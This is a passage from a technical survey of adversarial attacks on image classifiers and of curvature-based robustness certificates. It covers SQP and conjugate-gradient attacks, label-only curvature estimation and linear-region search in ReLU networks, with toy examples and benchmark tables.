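This rules out the curvature that would have helped in both of the report's toy examples. On the parabola, where the margin is 1 − x₁ − 2x₂², a step with sideways component t gives s · y = −4t². Crossing the kink in the ReLU example also gives a negative value, so BFGS cannot use either measurement if the attack minimises the margin alone. Including the squared distance in the objective adds upward curvature, which on the parabola keeps s · y positive as long as the margin's weight is below one half.

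### From penalties to constraints

An attack that uses L-BFGS needs the weight λ because the method cannot handle the condition that the answer be wrong. *Foolbox* also includes an attack based on sequential quadratic programming (SQP), which takes this condition as a constraint and so avoids the search over λ. SQP replaces one hard problem with a series of easier ones. At each iteration it finds the step p that solves

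minimise ∇D · p + ½ p · Hp

subject to: m + ∇m · p ≤ 0

where D is the distance from the original input, m is the margin and H is an estimate of the curvature. If D is half the squared ℓ₂ distance and H is the identity, the step leads to the point on the linearised boundary nearest to the original input. FAB, the first-order attack from the earlier comparison, steps towards the same point. A more accurate H also allows for the boundary's curvature.

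*NCVX* (Liang, Mitchell and Sun, 2022) presents PyGRANSO, a general-purpose SQP solver that builds H with BFGS. Established solvers such as Ipopt require smooth functions, but ReLU networks and the ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ distances have kinks. PyGRANSO requires only that the functions have derivatives almost everywhere, and it gets those derivatives from PyTorch. It allows a step to violate the constraints but penalizes the violation. If a proposed step would not reduce the violation enough, the solver gives the distance less weight and computes a new step. A line search then sets the step's length.

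Liang, Liang and colleagues first used the solver for fixed-budget attacks in *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓₚ Metrics* (2022), then extended it to minimum-norm attacks in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023).

### Folding thousands of constraints into one

Used without changes, PyGRANSO was slow and often gave poor results. One reason is the number of constraints. Every value in a CIFAR-10 image must be at least 0 and at most 1, which makes 6,144 constraints, and the quadratic problem gets harder with each one. Liang and colleagues fold them into a single constraint by collecting the amounts by which they are violated and requiring the length of that list to be zero:

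‖max(c(x′), 0)‖₂ ≤ 0

If one pixel is 1.03, another is −0.04 and the rest are valid, the folded constraint equals 0.05. It is zero only when every pixel is valid. Folding adds a kink, which would be a problem for most solvers.

The ℓ∞ distance needs a further change because its gradient is non-zero only for the pixel that has changed most, so each iteration would adjust very few pixels. Liang and colleagues instead minimise a new variable t, require every pixel's change to be at most t, and fold those constraints too. On one CIFAR-10 image, a fixed-budget search with both changes finished within ten minutes, while versions without folding did not. Rewriting the ℓ₁ distance in a similar way led to smaller perturbations on 17 of 18 images.

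Even then, the problem was badly scaled. Under ℓ∞, t is around 0.01, while the folded constraint adds up violations over thousands of pixels, so the solver mainly reduced the constraint violation and did little to reduce the distance. On one image, the search broke down after about 25 iterations with a much larger perturbation than necessary. Multiplying t by the square root of the number of pixel values fixed this.

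### The stopping test

FAB and APGD, a version of PGD that adapts its step size, stop after a fixed number of iterations, whereas PyGRANSO stops when the result passes a test. When Liang and colleagues let FAB and APGD run longer, many runs reached their best result well after the default limit of 100 iterations.

The gradient shrinks to zero near a smooth minimum, but not near a kink. The slope of |x|, for example, is −1 everywhere left of zero and 1 everywhere right of it. PyGRANSO therefore looks for the weighted average of gradients from several recent iterations that is closest to zero, allowing for curvature. For |x|, equal weights on the two slopes give exactly zero. PyGRANSO stops when this average and the constraint violation both fall below a tolerance, which was 0.01 in the timing experiments. That tolerance is loose for ℓ∞, where perturbations are only about 0.03, so the perturbation's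 size should be measured from the final image rather than taken from t.

If a point passes the test, no small move improves it to first order. The two boundary points where gradient attacks get stuck in the toy examples would pass, but neither is the nearest boundary point.

An experiment with two unusual norms, ℓ₁.₅ and ℓ₈, shows that this also happens on trained networks. Liang and colleagues estimated the minimum perturbations of 60 CIFAR-10 images, then used the same solver to search for errors within 80% of each estimate. The solver found an error for one image under ℓ₁.₅ and for four under ℓ₈, so those estimates were at least 25% too large. When they raised the limit to 120%, an error certainly existed within it, but the solver still found none for about 13% of the images under ℓ₁.₅.

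### PyGRANSO against first-order attacks

Liang and colleagues compared PyGRANSO with FAB on two adversarially trained networks, using 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset and norm | FAB: mean size | PyGRANSO: mean size | Mean difference per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁ | 13.92 | 12.02 | −1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 1.02 | 1.00 | −0.019 |
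| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | +0.0008 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₁ | 435.4 | 408.1 | −27.31 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₂ | 6.75 | 6.71 | −0.042 |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞ | 0.028 | 0.029 | +0.0009 |

Under ℓ₁, PyGRANSO's perturbations were 14% smaller on CIFAR-10 and 6% smaller on ImageNet-100. Under ℓ₂, the two attacks' perturbations were nearly the same size. Under ℓ∞, PyGRANSO's were about 3% larger on ImageNet-100, and the CIFAR-10 result is unclear because the equal means contradict the reported difference. Given how much the results vary between images, only the ℓ₁ differences and the ℓ∞ difference on ImageNet-100 are clearly larger than sampling error.

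The ℓ₁ gain is not strong evidence for quasi-Newton methods, because the table compares against only FAB. FMN, which uses only gradients, also had its largest gains under ℓ₁.

PyGRANSO was also faster than FAB on average, except under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10. FAB used its default of five runs of 100 iterations each. On the fixed-budget problem, PyGRANSO was about ten times slower than APGD and found roughly as many errors, provided it used the margin as its loss. The table shows accuracy under each attack.

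| Dataset and budget | APGD, margin | PyGRANSO, margin | PyGRANSO, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₁, 12 | 0.00% | 0.01% | 17.93% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂, 0.5 | 81.06% | 81.02% | 81.99% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 0.03 | 67.71% | 68.20% | 88.71% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ₂, 4.7 | 44.06% | 43.52% | 42.50% |
| ImageNet-100, ℓ∞, 0.016 | 47.54% | 47.72% | 73.92% |

With cross-entropy under ℓ∞, the solver barely lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network, which was 90.81% before the attack. Liang and colleagues again attribute this to scaling, since the gradient of the cross-entropy grows as the attack progresses and outweighs the constraints. Adding the errors PyGRANSO found to those APGD found with both losses lowered accuracy by at most another 0.4 percentage points.

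The solver has a clearer advantage with distances for which no simple projection exists. One is LPIPS, a perceptual distance that compares how a separate network responds to two images. At a budget of 0.5 on ImageNet-100, PyGRANSO with the margin loss fooled the classifier on every image without exceeding the budget. The best of three attacks designed for LPIPS succeeded on 97.0% of images, and the others on 56.8% and 38.5%. But 0.5 is a generous budget. When Liang and colleagues minimised the LPIPS distance on 85 images, every perturbation they found was much smaller. They had no other attack to compare those sizes with, although ALMA, a first-order attack, can also minimise distances other than norms.

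### ACG: a conjugate-gradient attack

Conjugate-gradient methods also learn from earlier gradients, but they store only the previous gradient and the previous direction. Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022) adapted one in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*. Their attack, ACG, raises the loss within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. If gₖ is the gradient at step k and uₖ is the search direction, it computes

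yₖ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ

βₖ = −(gₖ · yₖ) / (uₖ₋₁ · yₖ)

uₖ = gₖ + βₖ uₖ₋₁

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(uₖ) )

The first direction is the gradient. When we negate the quadratic example so that its minimum becomes a maximum, β is 0.64 after the first step and the new direction is (−12.96, 1.44), the same direction that BFGS produces.

But ACG then takes the sign of each entry, which leaves (−1, 1). The plain gradient at that point has the same signs, so ACG and PGD would take the same step. The conjugate direction is accurate because of the relative sizes of its entries, which the sign function discards. ACG can differ from PGD only at pixels where the previous direction is large enough to reverse the gradient's sign.

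When each attack had five starts of 100 iterations, ACG still found more errors than APGD on 63 of 64 networks trained to resist attacks. The gain was between 0.1 and 1.2 percentage points on 62 of them. On the other, a small CIFAR-10 network, ACG lowered accuracy from 50.33% to 44.23%, and the two attacks took about the same time, 21 and 22 minutes. On about three-quarters of the networks, a single run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of APGD.

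### ReACG and the case for a more varied search

In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found that β had a magnitude of around 500 in some iterations of ACG, so the gradient contributed almost nothing and ACG repeated its previous direction. Their version, ReACG, checks whether β is large compared with the typical ratio between the entries of the gradient and those of the previous direction. If so, it recomputes β from gradients scaled to unit length and uses the new value if it is smaller. ReACG also keeps large steps for longer, on a schedule that they tuned on five CIFAR-10 networks.

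They tested the three attacks on 30 networks with 100 iterations each, starting from the original image and using the margin loss. These are the accuracies for five of the networks:

| Network | APGD | ACG | ReACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 (Peng) | 71.92% | 71.66% | 71.60% |
| CIFAR-10, two networks combined (Bai) | 69.42% | 69.78% | 70.10% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 36.75% | 36.15% | 35.88% |
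| ImageNet, Swin-L | 61.34% | 60.84% | 60.74% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T with a convolutional stem | 51.66% | 51.04% | 50.70% |

ReACG lowered accuracy the most on 25 of the 30 networks. APGD was best on the three that combine two networks. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ACG overtook ReACG in runs of 400 iterations or more, but on ImageNet, ReACG stayed ahead up to 1,000 iterations.

Both ACG and ReACG are fixed-budget attacks, so what improves is the number of errors found, not directly the size of the perturbations.

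Yamamura and colleagues attribute the gain to a more varied search, not a better model of the loss. ACG moved further per iteration than APGD, and projection back into the budget undid less of its movement. The target, meaning the wrong class with the highest logit, changed at least once for 42% of the CIFAR-10 images under ACG, compared with 1.4% under APGD. Of the images on which only ACG succeeded, 96% ended with a different target under ACG than under APGD.

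Those figures are correlations, but another of their experiments comes closer to testing the cause. On the network with the 6-point gain, they switched between the two kinds of direction partway through a run. Starting with conjugate directions and finishing with plain gradients kept the whole gain, with accuracy at about 44.2%. The reverse order lost most or all of it, with accuracy between 49.1% and 50.3%. The early steps are as long as twice the budget, far too long for a local curvature estimate to be reliable, so exploration is the more plausible explanation. The ReACG experiments support this, since changing only the step schedule helped about as much as correcting β.

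If variety is what matters, PGD can also get it by targeting each wrong class in turn. ACG's practical advantage is that it tries several classes in one run.

### Estimating curvature from labels alone

Some attackers see only the network's predicted label, not its gradients or logits. They can still learn about the decision boundary by checking which side of it a point lies on. *GSBAᴷ* (2025) describes one such attack, Tangent Attack, which assumes the boundary is a hemisphere. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (CDBA; Sun, 2025) instead estimates the boundary's curvature during the attack.

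CDBA extends the earlier attack CGBA, which starts from an image on the decision boundary and moves it closer to the original. CGBA adds small random changes to the boundary image, records which ones keep it on the wrong side, and averages them to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. That direction and the line back to the original define a plane. If the boundary were straight in this plane, its nearest point to the original would lie on a semicircle whose diameter joins the original to the current boundary image. CGBA runs a binary search along this semicircle to find a new boundary point.

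Sun then assumes that the boundary between the old and new points is an arc of a circle. Each possible curvature gives a different arc, with its own nearest point to the original image, and these nearest points form a curve. Another binary search finds where the network's prediction changes along that curve. This crossing gives both a shorter perturbation and an estimate of the curvature. To save queries, CDBA skips this search when an initial check suggests that the boundary is nearly flat. It also shortens the sideways movement by a quarter, which helps it avoid local minima in later iterations.

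Sun tested the attack on 100 pairs of ImageNet images, where the second image of each pair supplied the target class. CGBA-H is the version of CGBA for targeted attacks. The table gives the mean ℓ₂ size of the perturbations.

| Queries | CGBA | CGBA-H | CDBA without shortening | CDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 96.93 | 82.78 | 81.72 | 82.25 |
| 500 | 94.11 | 74.13 | 73.86 | 73.85 |
| 750 | 91.63 | 68.60 | 68.37 | 67.69 |
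| 1,000 | 89.05 | 63.91 | 64.23 | 62.78 |

After 1,000 queries, CDBA's perturbations were 1.8% smaller than CGBA-H's, but without the shortened movement they were slightly larger. All of these perturbations are still hundreds of times larger than those that untargeted gradient attacks find on ordinarily trained ImageNet networks.

The curvature estimates are rough. With 10 to 40 queries on a CIFAR-10 network, the estimated perpendicular was typically 38 to 48 degrees off within the plane, and the estimated curvature fell with more queries. Sun found flatter boundaries in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones, as Paiton and colleagues did with full access to their networks. But Sun's ImageNet measurements come from boundary points 30 to 80 units from the original image, so they are little guide to how the boundary curves near the smallest perturbation.

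## Proving a perturbation smallest by bounding curvature

A bound on the curvature at every input can rule out an error closer than the one an attack has found. Estimating curvature only at the points the attack visits can improve its search but cannot give this guarantee. If the margin's slope never changes faster than a known rate, the margin's value and slope at one point limit how low it can fall nearby. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, used such bounds to compute ℓ₂ certificates for networks with smooth activation functions. For some inputs, the same calculation finds the minimum perturbation and proves that no smaller one exists.

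### A penalty problem with no false minima

The method minimises

½‖δ‖₂² + η · m(x + δ)

where m is the margin and η is a positive weight. This resembles Carlini and Wagner's objective, except that their penalty stops at zero, while this one keeps falling as the margin becomes negative. On the decision boundary the margin is zero, so the objective there is just half the squared distance. If the lowest value of the objective over all δ is v, no boundary point can be closer than √(2v).

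This works only if v really is the lowest value, and gradient descent on a network usually offers no such assurance. The curvature limits provide it. Suppose that the eigenvalues of the margin's Hessian, which are its curvatures along perpendicular directions, lie between −A and B at every input. The distance term has a curvature of 1 in every direction, so the whole objective has a curvature of at least 1 − ηA. As long as η is at most 1/A, the problem is convex and every local minimum is a global one. (Negative weights down to −1/B also keep it convex, but they give no useful bound for a correctly classified input.)

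The best weight η is easy to find, because raising η improves the bound if the solution is still classified correctly, and lowering it improves the bound if the solution is past the boundary. When the solution for some allowed η lies exactly on the boundary, its distance equals the lower bound, so it is the minimum perturbation. If η reaches 1/A first, the result is only a lower bound.

Second derivatives enter this calculation only through A, so the search can use ordinary gradients and needs no Hessian-vector products. With more than two classes, the calculation runs once for each wrong class, on the difference between two logits, and the smallest of the resulting bounds is the overall bound. The problem as written does not include pixel limits. The lower bound is still valid, but a perturbation proved smallest this way may not produce a valid image.

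### Where the proof succeeds and where it fails

Put the input at the origin and let the margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁ − ½A x₂²

The Hessian has eigenvalues 0 and −A, and the objective becomes

½x₁² − ηx₁ + ½(1 − ηA)x₂² + η

For η below 1/A, the solution is (η, 0) and the lowest value is η − ½η².

When the curve is gentle, with A = 0.5, η can go up to 2. The lowest value is largest at η = 1, where it is 0.5 and the solution is (1, 0). That point is on the boundary, and no boundary point can be closer than √(2 × 0.5) = 1, so it is the nearest. DeepFool would have stopped at the same point after one step, but it would not have proved that the point was the nearest.

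With A = 4, the margin is that of the parabola used earlier, whose nearest errors are at distance 0.661, and η cannot exceed 0.25. At η = 0.25, the objective no longer depends on x₂, so a search started at the origin ends at (0.25, 0). The margin there is still 0.75, so the search has not found an adversarial perturbation. However, the objective's value, 0.219, proves that every error is at least 0.661 away. This bound equals the true minimum because the margin is quadratic. For a network, the bound would normally be below the true minimum.

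In practice A is itself an overestimate, which weakens the result:

| Margin | Value of A used | Best allowed η | Proven lower bound | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x₁ − 0.25x₂² | 0.5 (exact) | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 − x₁ − 0.25x₂² | 2 | 0.5 | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| 1 − x₁ − 0.25x₂² | 10 | 0.1 | 0.436 | 1.000 |
| 1 − x₁ − 2x₂² | 4 (exact) | 0.25 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| 1 − x₁ − 2x₂² | 10 | 0.1 | 0.436 | 0.661 |

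There is a simple link to the earlier curvature test, by which a boundary point at distance d can be a local minimum only if the boundary's curvature there is at most 1/d. At a solution on the boundary, the gradients of the two terms cancel, so d = η‖∇m‖. The condition η ≤ 1/A then becomes

A / ‖∇m‖ ≤ 1/d

The left side is the sharpest curvature the boundary could have at that point, given A. Because A holds at every input, passing this stricter test proves that the point is the nearest on the whole boundary. For a given A and steepness, the proof works only when the boundary is close, so it is hardest to obtain for the inputs on which the network is most robust.

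A fixed-budget version looks for the lowest margin within a radius ρ by minimising

m(x + δ) + ½λ(‖δ‖₂² − ρ²)

This is convex when λ is at least A. If the solution has length ρ, no other perturbation within the budget gives a lower margin. PGD cannot prove this. The method works for every radius up to 2 on the gentle curve, but only up to 0.25 on the parabola, because beyond that a sideways move lowers the margin further.

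### Computing the limit, and why depth loosens it

For a network with one hidden layer, the margin is a weighted sum of units, Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ), plus a constant, and its Hessian is

H = Σ vⱼ σ″(zⱼ) wⱼwⱼᵀ

where zⱼ is the input to unit j. The second derivative of a smooth activation stays within fixed limits: between 0 and 0.25 for softplus, and between −0.77 and 0.77 for tanh. Replacing each σ″(zⱼ) with its worst value gives a fixed matrix, whose lowest eigenvalue supplies A for every input at once. The result is pessimistic, since it treats all the units as if they could be at their most curved points together.

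This proof does not apply to ReLU networks, because a ReLU's slope jumps at its kink and no finite A bounds the margin's curvature there.

For deeper networks, Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, build the limit up layer by layer. Let S be the greatest steepness of a function and K the greatest rate at which its slope changes. When f is applied to the output of g,

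K(f∘g) ≤ S(f) · K(g) + K(f) · S(g)²

If every layer has S = 2 and K = 1, the limits on curvature after one, two, three and four layers are 1, 6, 28 and 120. These limits would be accurate only if the steepest direction of each layer fed into the steepest and most curved directions of the next. The directions rarely line up this way in a trained network, so the limits are too high, and the overestimate grows with every layer.

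Entesari and colleagues recover some of this loss by bounding the steepness of several layers together instead of multiplying separate limits. They can also measure changes only from the given input, rather than between any two points. The slope of tanh reaches 1, for example, but a straight line from its value at 2 to any other point on the curve has a slope below 0.582. On a six-layer MNIST network, their curvature limits gave larger certified radii than Singla and Feizi's under the same certification procedure. The method also handles convolutional layers efficiently and covers the ELU activation, whose slope is continuous but whose second derivative jumps at zero.

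They also replace the optimisation with a formula. If g is the length of the margin's gradient at the input, no error can be closer than

( −g + √(g² + 2Km) ) / K

For the parabola, this formula gives 0.5, less than the 0.661 from the optimisation, because it allows for the case where the steepest direction is also the most curved. In the parabola example, the two directions are at right angles.

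The same reasoning can guarantee an error. A margin that cannot bend much must reach zero if the perturbation goes far enough against the gradient, and when g² is at least 2Km this happens by

( g − √(g² − 2Km) ) / K

With a margin of 1, a gradient of length 1 and K = 0.2, the minimum perturbation lies between 0.92 and 1.13. The second formula has no solution with the parabola's K of 4.

### Training with a curvature penalty

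The curvature limit depends only on the weights and is differentiable, so it can serve as a penalty in the training loss. Reducing A allows a larger η, and the condition for a complete proof holds for more inputs. The penalty also makes the network less flexible, which can reduce its accuracy.

On MNIST, Singla and Feizi certified 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% of images within a fixed ℓ₂ radius for networks of two, three and four layers. Training based on interval-bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, reached 44.96%, 44.74% and 44.66%. The lead shrank from 25 points to 9 as the networks got deeper, as expected from curvature bounds that loosen with each layer.

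Entesari and colleagues report certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 at three ℓ₂ radii. The steepness-based training in the table is an earlier method that controls the network's steepness but not its curvature.

| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six fully connected layers | Ordinary | 61.89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six fully connected layers | Steepness-based | 60.63% | 42.73% | 24.75% | 12.6% |
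| Six fully connected layers | Curvature penalty | 62.1% | 52.09% | 40.8% | 29.17% |
| Six convolutional, two fully connected | Ordinary | 79.95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Six convolutional, two fully connected | Steepness-based | 58.57% | 36.25% | 18.36% | 7.37% |
| Six convolutional, two fully connected | Curvature penalty | 61.15% | 49.53% | 33.36% | 16.95% |

The penalty lowered the convolutional network's clean accuracy by 19 points. Without special training, neither network had any certified images, even at the smallest radius. These certificates therefore provide little information about the minimum perturbations of ordinary networks.

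For a network trained with the penalty, they can limit how many errors a gradient attack could have missed. One six-layer CIFAR-10 network was 56.19% accurate on clean images. Within a radius of 0.14, the certificate covered 47.16% of images, and PGD left 48.46% correctly classified, so PGD could have missed errors on at most 1.3% of the images. The formula that guarantees an error applied to 645 of the 10,000 images at this radius, while PGD found errors on 773. Entesari and colleagues put the true robust accuracy between 47.16% and 49.74% using the two formulas alone, but PGD's result lowers the upper figure to 48.46%. This case favours PGD because training had made the network unusually flat and the radius was small.

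### Limiting how fast the Hessian changes

An exact solver can work through the on/off patterns of a ReLU network, but a smooth network has no such patterns. One alternative is branch and bound, which splits the region around an input into smaller pieces until the bounds on the output in each piece are tight enough. With enough splitting, it can determine whether an error exists, except when the margin is smaller than its tolerance.

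Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, make each piece's limit tighter by using the actual Hessian at its centre. Applied to a margin, their ℓ₂ bound says that a perturbation of length r leaves it no lower than

m − gr − ½cr² − ⅙Tr³

Here c is the strongest downward curvature at the centre, or zero if there is none, and T is an upper bound on how fast the Hessian can change. Over a small region the cubic term is tiny, and c may be much smaller than the worst curvature anywhere in the network.

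They compared this with a method that uses the local gradient and a bound on curvature, testing both on a tanh network that steers a simulated quadrotor.

| Tolerance | Branches, gradient only | Branches, with Hessian | Time, gradient only | Time, with Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 908,000 | 119,700 | 320 s | 109 s |
| 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 434,800 | 555 s | 531 s |

Using the Hessian cut the number of branches by a factor of 3.7 at the finer tolerance, but saved only 4% of the time because each branch took longer. The network has six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Both the splitting and the full Hessian require much more computation for an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

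### How curved an activation should be

Certificates favour activations with small second derivatives, but robustness under attack may not. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained networks with a family of activations whose greatest second derivative they could set. Accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 peaked when that value was between 4 and 10, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with three training methods. These are results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

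| Activation | Greatest second derivative | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mish | 0.362 | 82.63% | 48.75% |
| Swish | 0.5 | 82.53% | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.798 | 84.88% | 51.69% |
| ELU | 1.0 | 78.39% | 43.11% |
| Swish, rescaled | 7.0 | 87.24% | 54.79% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 85.23% | 51.37% |

The rescaled Swish gained 3.4 points over ReLU, though each setting had only one training run. Curvature is not the only influence, since ELU did worst despite having a higher value than Mish, Swish or GELU.

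Yu and colleagues argue that too little curvature makes the network nearly linear, while too much leads training to a sharp minimum of the loss. Their rescaled Swish is σ(αz)/α, where σ is ordinary Swish, so a network with ordinary Swish can reproduce it by multiplying the weights before each unit by α and dividing those after it by α. Lowering the curvature through α can therefore make the network nearly linear only by changing which functions training tends to reach, not which ones the network can represent. They also measure the Hessian of the loss with respect to the weights, in networks without adversarial training. This Hessian provides no certificate, because it is a different quantity from the curvature of the margin with respect to the input.

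For a network with one hidden layer and fixed weights, raising Swish's greatest second derivative from 0.5 to 7 would make the curvature limit 14 times larger and cut the highest allowed η by the same factor. Training might offset this by making the weights smaller, but the experiments do not test that. An earlier study, *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021), found that low-curvature activations narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. The two results are compatible, because a network can have a small gap and still be less accurate on both sets.

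## Searching a ReLU network's linear regions

Curvature bounds do not apply to ReLU networks, but these networks are linear within each region, so the smallest adversarial perturbation in a given region is easy to compute. The hard part is choosing which regions to search. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) uses this approach to attack fully connected networks. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extends the attack to convolutional networks with up to 2.9 million units.

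### The smallest perturbation inside one region

Take any point y and note which ReLU units are on there. As long as no unit switches, every unit's input is a linear function of the image. Keeping the on/off pattern fixed then requires one linear inequality per unit. The points that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a shape with flat faces. Inside it, the margin mₖ between the correct class and a rival class k is also linear, and the attack solves

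minimise ‖δ‖

subject to: mₖ(x + δ) ≤ 0, and x + δ lies in the polytope and in [0, 1]ᵈ

This is a quadratic program under ℓ₂ and a linear program under ℓ₁ or ℓ∞. Both are convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The attack solves the problem for each rival class and keeps the smallest perturbation. If the decision boundary does not pass through the region, the problem has no solution.

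For example, put the input at the origin, ignore the pixel limits, and let the margin be

m(x₁, x₂) = 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ + max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

The single ReLU unit switches on when x₂ exceeds 0.5, which gives two regions.

| Region | Margin | Nearest point on the extended boundary | Nearest error inside the region | ℓ₂ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ at most 0.5 (unit off) | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ | (0.4, 0.8), outside the region | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 |
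| x₂ at least 0.5 (unit on) | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | (0.75, 0.75), inside the region | (0.75, 0.75) | 1.061 |

The linear formula for the region containing the input gives an error at distance 0.894, but that point lies beyond the kink, where the true margin is still 0.3, so the network classifies it correctly. Adding the region's inequality moves the solution to the kink, at distance 1.118. The nearest error in the other region is at distance 1.061. Since there are only two regions, this is the minimum perturbation.

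### Choosing the next region

Checking every region would always find the minimum, but a layer of 1,024 units has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible on/off patterns, or about 10³⁰⁸. Moving from each solution to the neighbouring regions does not work either, because the solution usually lies where several faces of the polytope meet. If 20 kinks cross at a point, about a million regions can meet there.

Croce and Hein therefore choose regions at random near the best errors found so far. Their attack starts from DeepFool's perturbation, shortened by a binary search, and also solves the region that contains the original image. It then alternates between two kinds of search:

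- Exploration keeps ten perturbations, each at most 1.5 times as long as the best, and samples random points around all of them.
- Local search samples points only around the best perturbation.

For each sampled point, the attack solves for the smallest adversarial perturbation within the linear region that contains the point. The sampling radius shrinks over three rounds, and the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

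In the earlier ReLU example, where gradient attacks stop at (3, 0), about 24% of the first samples around that point would land across the kink. Solving the region on the other side gives the nearest error, at distance 1.094. But in 3,072 dimensions, these samples would almost never cross the kink, for the same reason that PGD's random starts would not. The search has more chances to succeed in a trained network, because the network has many kinks and the solution for a region can lie far from the sampled point. Croce and colleagues found single regions containing traffic-sign images that looked quite different from one another.

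### Results on fully connected networks

On two tiny MNIST networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units, the region search matched an exact solver's minimum on all 50 images tested. The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations were on average 2.7% and 6.9% larger than the minimum, and about 45% larger on the worst image. The region search took about two seconds or less per image, while the exact solver took more than 1,000 seconds.

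Croce and Hein then attacked 18 larger networks under ℓ₂. The networks had one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 units and were trained on MNIST, German traffic signs or CIFAR-10, with or without adversarial training. On 16 of them, Carlini-Wagner perturbations were on average 1.3% to 9.0% longer than those from the region search. DeepFool's were longer on all 18, by 5% to 111%.

The two exceptions were the ten-layer MNIST networks, where Carlini-Wagner perturbations were on average at most about 1% shorter than those from the region search. On one of these networks, however, the Carlini-Wagner attack failed on 12% of the images, and the average excludes them. Results for individual images varied much more. The Carlini-Wagner perturbation was 27% as long as the one from the region search in one case and five times as long in another.

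More searching helped but did not remove the failures. On one MNIST network, Croce and Hein took the 79 images where the Carlini-Wagner perturbation was more than 5% shorter than the one their region search found. They ran the search repeatedly on these images, starting each time from its previous result. After seven runs, it had found a smaller perturbation than Carlini-Wagner on 24 of the 79 images.

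### What the larger version approximates

For the largest network in the 2019 paper, a table of all the region's inequalities would have almost nine billion entries. Croce and colleagues don't build this table, because their solver only needs its products with vectors, which it computes with forward and backward passes through the network. These passes still compute the network's gradients, so the attack is "gradient-free" only in the sense that it doesn't descend a loss.

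They also give up exact solutions within each region. Their solver works on the dual problem, whose value never exceeds the length of the shortest perturbation in the region. If that value rises above the length of the best perturbation so far, the attack can abandon the region. Otherwise the solver stops after 500 steps, and its solution may violate some of the inequalities. The attack runs the network on the resulting image, and if the network still classifies it correctly, the attack tries points slightly further out. The network misclassifies every image the attack reports, but the attack may miss the smallest perturbation in the region. The new solver was about three orders of magnitude faster than the commercial one used in 2018.

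The choice of regions also changed: the attack starts from nearby training images of other classes and checks 400 or 500 regions per start. Half of its samples lie at a distance from the best point of at most 1.6% of the current perturbation's length, or 0.2% in some experiments.

### Where the established attacks overstated robustness

The table gives accuracy under each attack on the first 500 test images. PGD ran for 40 steps from each of 10,000 random starts, and Carlini-Wagner ran for 100,000 iterations at each of 40 penalty weights.

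| Network | ℓ₂ radius | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 1.5 | 10.6% | 8.8% | 19.8% | 7.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training under ℓ₂ | 2.5 | 36.6% | 46.4% | 67.4% | 41.6% |
| MNIST, adversarial training under ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 74.8% | 77.6% | 93.2% | 25.8% |
| MNIST, adversarial training under ℓ∞ | 2.0 | 53.6% | 64.4% | 91.8% | 3.2% |
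| MNIST, provably robust training under ℓ∞ | 1.5 | 42.8% | 64.2% | 68.2% | 25.0% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial training under ℓ∞ | 1.25 | 13.0% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.2 | 42.2% | 43.2% | 51.2% | 43.4% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training under ℓ₂ | 1.0 | 32.2% | 20.4% | 30.0% | 21.6% |

The gaps are largest on the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained under ℓ∞. At a radius of 2.0, its accuracy stayed above 50% under each of the three established attacks but fell to 3.2% under the region search. The established attacks also did badly on MNIST networks trained for provable robustness under ℓ∞.

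On CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner did slightly better on average than the region search, but the region search was never more than 1.4 points behind the best attack on the three standard networks. On two much larger CIFAR-10 networks, PGD with 1,000 starts and the region search were within three points of each other at every radius, although that test used only 100 images. PGD beat the region search by five points on the MNIST network trained under ℓ₂.

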